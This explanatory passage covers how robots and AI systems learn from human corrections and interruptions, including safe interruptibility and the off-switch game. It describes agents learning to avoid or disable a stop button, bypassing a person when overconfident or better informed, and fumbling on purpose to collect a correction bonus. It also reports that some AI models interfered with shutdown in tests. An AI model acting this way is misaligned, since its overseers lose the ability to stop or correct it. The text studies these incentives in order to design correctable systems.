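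After this practice, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as before when folding varied laundry and making espresso, and failed about half as often. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the corrections. In box assembly, output doubled after two rounds of practice, each with 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. But the robot also folded 50 percent more T-shirts and shorts per hour after practice without any corrections. In another test without corrections, it learned to stop folding a shirt with the collar facing down, and succeeded 97 percent of the time.

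Amin, Aniceto and colleagues think corrections help mainly with large mistakes and with solutions that the robot wouldn't find by itself. They don't expect corrections to improve finer qualities such as speed, because taking over disrupts the work and even experts are inconsistent. Labelling every correction positive is therefore a simplification. *ROVE* (2026), which deals with humanoid robots that are hard to steer remotely, warns that a robot trained to copy imperfect corrections can learn hesitant or wrong movements. *BEE* (2026) observes that people's corrections are consistent in some dimensions of a movement and vary in others, and keeps the robot close to the human example only in the consistent ones.

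*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people correct robots. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks, and the researchers compared their actions with those of a program that had mastered the tasks. People usually took over when the robot had stopped making progress, not right after a single bad action. Their corrections were worse than the full demonstrations people gave, and often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side.

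The researchers concluded that a robot should treat a correction as something worth trying, not as the right answer. Their method adds a small bonus to the reward for each corrected action. This creates a new danger, which a small calculation shows. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1, and each step of delay multiplies the value of what follows by 0.9. A good grasp, followed by success, is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A fumble requires a correction before the robot succeeds, so it should be worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But if the correction carries a bonus of 0.5, the fumble is worth

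0.9 × (0.5 + 0.9) = 1.26

and the robot learns to fumble so that somebody will help it. Teegavarapu and colleagues avoid this by keeping two estimates of value. The bonus raises the value of the correction itself, but the system values earlier actions without it, so the fumble stays at 0.81. When the researchers removed this separation, performance fell as the bonus grew.

On a real robot arm, the method had success rates 10 to 50 percent higher than the alternatives, with almost 30 percent less human effort. In two harder tasks with a two-armed robot, it put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50 percent of 30 attempts and poured coffee beans into a beaker in 70 percent of 10 attempts, while the best alternative succeeded in 0 and 30 percent. In a simulated comparison where four people gave corrections, HG-DAgger did worse because it copied their flawed corrections too closely. Only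 one person gave corrections on the real robot arm, so the results might differ with other people.

### What the records leave out

A log of overrides from the benefits office has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show why the caseworker removed a flag. For the applicant with the tax refund, it contains m = 0.2, u = 0.8 and a removed flag. The caseworker may have objected to the data, the weights or the threshold, or known something that none of them covers. A developer who wants the system to agree with her could lower the weight of u from 0.6 to 0.5. The score would then be 0.08 + 0.40 = 0.48, which would remove the flag for this applicant, but also for anyone with the same numbers whose deposit really has no explanation.

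If she corrects the deposit instead, the log records that u should have been 0.1 because the money was a tax refund. The scoring formula gives the right answer with the right u, so the developer can leave it unchanged and train the program that reads deposit descriptions to recognise tax refunds. The correction therefore shows which part of the system needs to improve, provided that the correction is true. A system trained on the loan officers' manipulated entries would learn that weak borrowers look like strong ones.

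For the applicant who was in hospital, there is no wrong value to correct. Training on that override would teach the system to ignore missed reports. The developer should add a field for hospital stays first, or leave the case out of the training data if that isn't possible.

Cases in which the person did nothing are the hardest to learn from. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats whatever a robot does without a takeover as good enough and its last actions before a takeover as bad. With this extra information, a car learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert driving. But Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly what makes a person step in. If people respond to a lack of progress, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found, the mistake may have come well before the takeover. In their experiment, another method that penalised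 the moments before a takeover failed to learn in the time allowed when real people supervised it.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, try to model the decision to step in. In their example, a household robot moves quickly toward a jar at the edge of a counter. Someone who expects it to hit the jar is more likely to take over if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. She is less likely to take over if doing so is a lot of trouble. In simplified form,

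chance of a takeover = Φ(d − c)

where d is how much better her action would be than what she expects from the robot, c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability. If d is 1.5, the chance is 93 percent when taking over costs nothing, 69 percent when c is 1, and 7 percent when c is 3. Inaction is therefore good evidence of approval when stepping in is easy, and very weak evidence when it is hard.

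The model assumes that the person is watching. Suppose the benefits office raises 1,000 flags, 100 of them wrong. The caseworker catches 80 percent of the wrong flags in the files she opens and never removes a correct one.

| Files she opens | Wrong flags she removes | Wrong flags that remain | Share of remaining flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 20 | 2.2% |
| A quarter, at random | 20 | 80 | 8.2% |
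| None | 0 | 100 | 10% |

A system that treats every remaining flag as approved would learn from 20, 80 or 100 false examples, and the override log alone doesn't show which number is correct. The office can reduce the problem by recording which files she opened and training the system only on those.

### Learning to avoid the stop button

So far, the danger has been that a system learns too little from a person's actions, or the wrong thing. A system can also learn about the person, and in particular how to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), illustrate this with a warehouse robot that learns by reinforcement, which means that it tries actions and comes to favour those that bring more reward. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because the second job is more important. Half the time it rains, and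 a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Leaving out the time it takes to go outside, the average reward for fetching a box is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Because the robot is sometimes stopped, its average reward for fetching boxes is less than the 0.6 it gets for staying indoors. It therefore learns to stay indoors, although its designers want it to fetch boxes. Staying indoors is a fairly harmless way to avoid being stopped. A robot that could disable the stop button might learn to do that instead, since it would then get the full reward of 1 for every box it fetched.

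An earlier proposal was to compensate the robot for its loss, for example by giving it a reward of 1 for every trip that a person cuts short. The reward has to match the loss exactly, because the robot still gains by avoiding interruptions if the reward is too low, and gains by causing them if it is too high. Leaving the interrupted trips out of the training data doesn't reliably help either, because this is likely to introduce its own bias, according to Orseau and Armstrong.

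"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes making the interruption part of the robot rather than part of its environment. When someone presses a button to interrupt the robot, it temporarily follows different instructions, such as "stop". An agent is safely interruptible if, despite such interruptions, it learns to behave as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Such an agent has no reason to prevent or seek interruptions.

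Whether a learning method has this property can depend on a small detail. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the value of each action, written Q, by adding the immediate reward, r, to the value of what comes next:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

The factor γ, which reduces the value of later rewards, is 1 here for simplicity. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0, and the person forces it to stop half the time. Q-learning uses the best next action, so it values going outside at 1 and the robot goes. Sarsa averages over the actions the robot took, including the forced stops, so it values going outside at 0.5 and the robot stays indoors. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible, but Sarsa is not. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by replacing the forced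 action in its calculation with one the robot would have chosen itself.

The proofs require the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if somebody always stops it at the same point. The button must sometimes fail early in training, with a chance of failure that shrinks toward zero. This is acceptable in a simulation but not when a real robot is about to hurt someone. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. Developers now train many language models with methods of this family.

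Safe interruptibility also conflicts with learning from takeovers. HG-DAgger trains the system on every takeover, while a safely interruptible robot must learn nothing from being stopped. Which approach is right depends on whether the rewards are complete. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have specified the task correctly, in which case an interruption gives the robot no new information about the task. But if rain ruins the robot's motor and nobody included that in the rewards, the robot should learn from the interruptions to stay indoors when it rains.

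### The off-switch game

A system that can plan may avoid being stopped even if nobody has ever stopped it before. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that a system pursuing a goal will by default resist being switched off if it can predict that this would prevent it from reaching the goal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that such a system would have a reason to leave its off switch alone if it aimed at what a person wants, was uncertain what that is, and treated the person's use of the switch as evidence.

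In the game, a robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The expected values are

acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

switching itself off: 0

deferring to a person who always judges rightly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

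Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the robot's other options, because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. By contrast, compensating the robot for being stopped at best makes it indifferent to the switch.

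Now suppose the person errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

| Person's error rate, e | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

At e = 0.4, deferring is no longer better than acting. More generally, if the robot's estimated probability p that the action is good is at least 0.5, deferring is better only if e is less than 1 − p, which means the person must be wrong less often than the robot's own estimated error rate. The same condition applies to the benefits office's overseer if she errs equally often on right and wrong decisions, because she then reduces the number of errors only if her error rate is below the system's.

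Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. For human error in general, they assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, which is more realistic than assuming a fixed error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

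### When the robot is too sure

The robot acts on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. Suppose the true probability is still 0.6 but the robot puts it at 0.95, and the person errs 10 percent of the time. The robot values acting at 9 and deferring at 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, so it bypasses the person. At the true probability, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5. The robot therefore ignores the switch when it is confident and mistaken, which is the kind of case people want a switch for.

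Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. If it has 20 possible actions and no idea which one the person wants, it will propose one at random, and she will have to refuse most of its proposals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more options loses more useful work for the same incentive to defer. They conclude that an overconfident system is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective, so a system's uncertainty has to be accurate. This is demanding because an error in the robot's estimate also weakens its incentive to defer, which was meant to protect people from the robot's errors.

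"The Off-Switch Game" itself points out another limit. In the game, the robot can learn whether the action is good only from the person's decision. Suppose it could find out another way, which would reduce its payoff from 6 to 5. Deferring to a person who errs 20 percent of the time is worth 4, so the robot would do better to disable the switch, investigate, and decide by itself. A system therefore gains less from asking people what they want as it gets better at working that out on its own.

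The game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies the case where the players see only part of the situation. Suppose a robot has seen that a harmful-looking action is worth +10, but it can't explain this to the person. She reasonably switches it off, so deferring is worth 0 and acting is worth +10. The robot has a reason to bypass her even though its goals match hers and she has correctly judged what she can see. In this example, giving her the missing information would remove that reason.

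The game describes the incentives of an idealised robot. It doesn't predict what existing AI models will do, because developers don't usually build them around explicit estimates of what a person wants. In recent tests, most models complied with instructions to shut down, but others sometimes interfered with the shutdown. Even a system designed to accept correction therefore needs a stop mechanism outside the agent.
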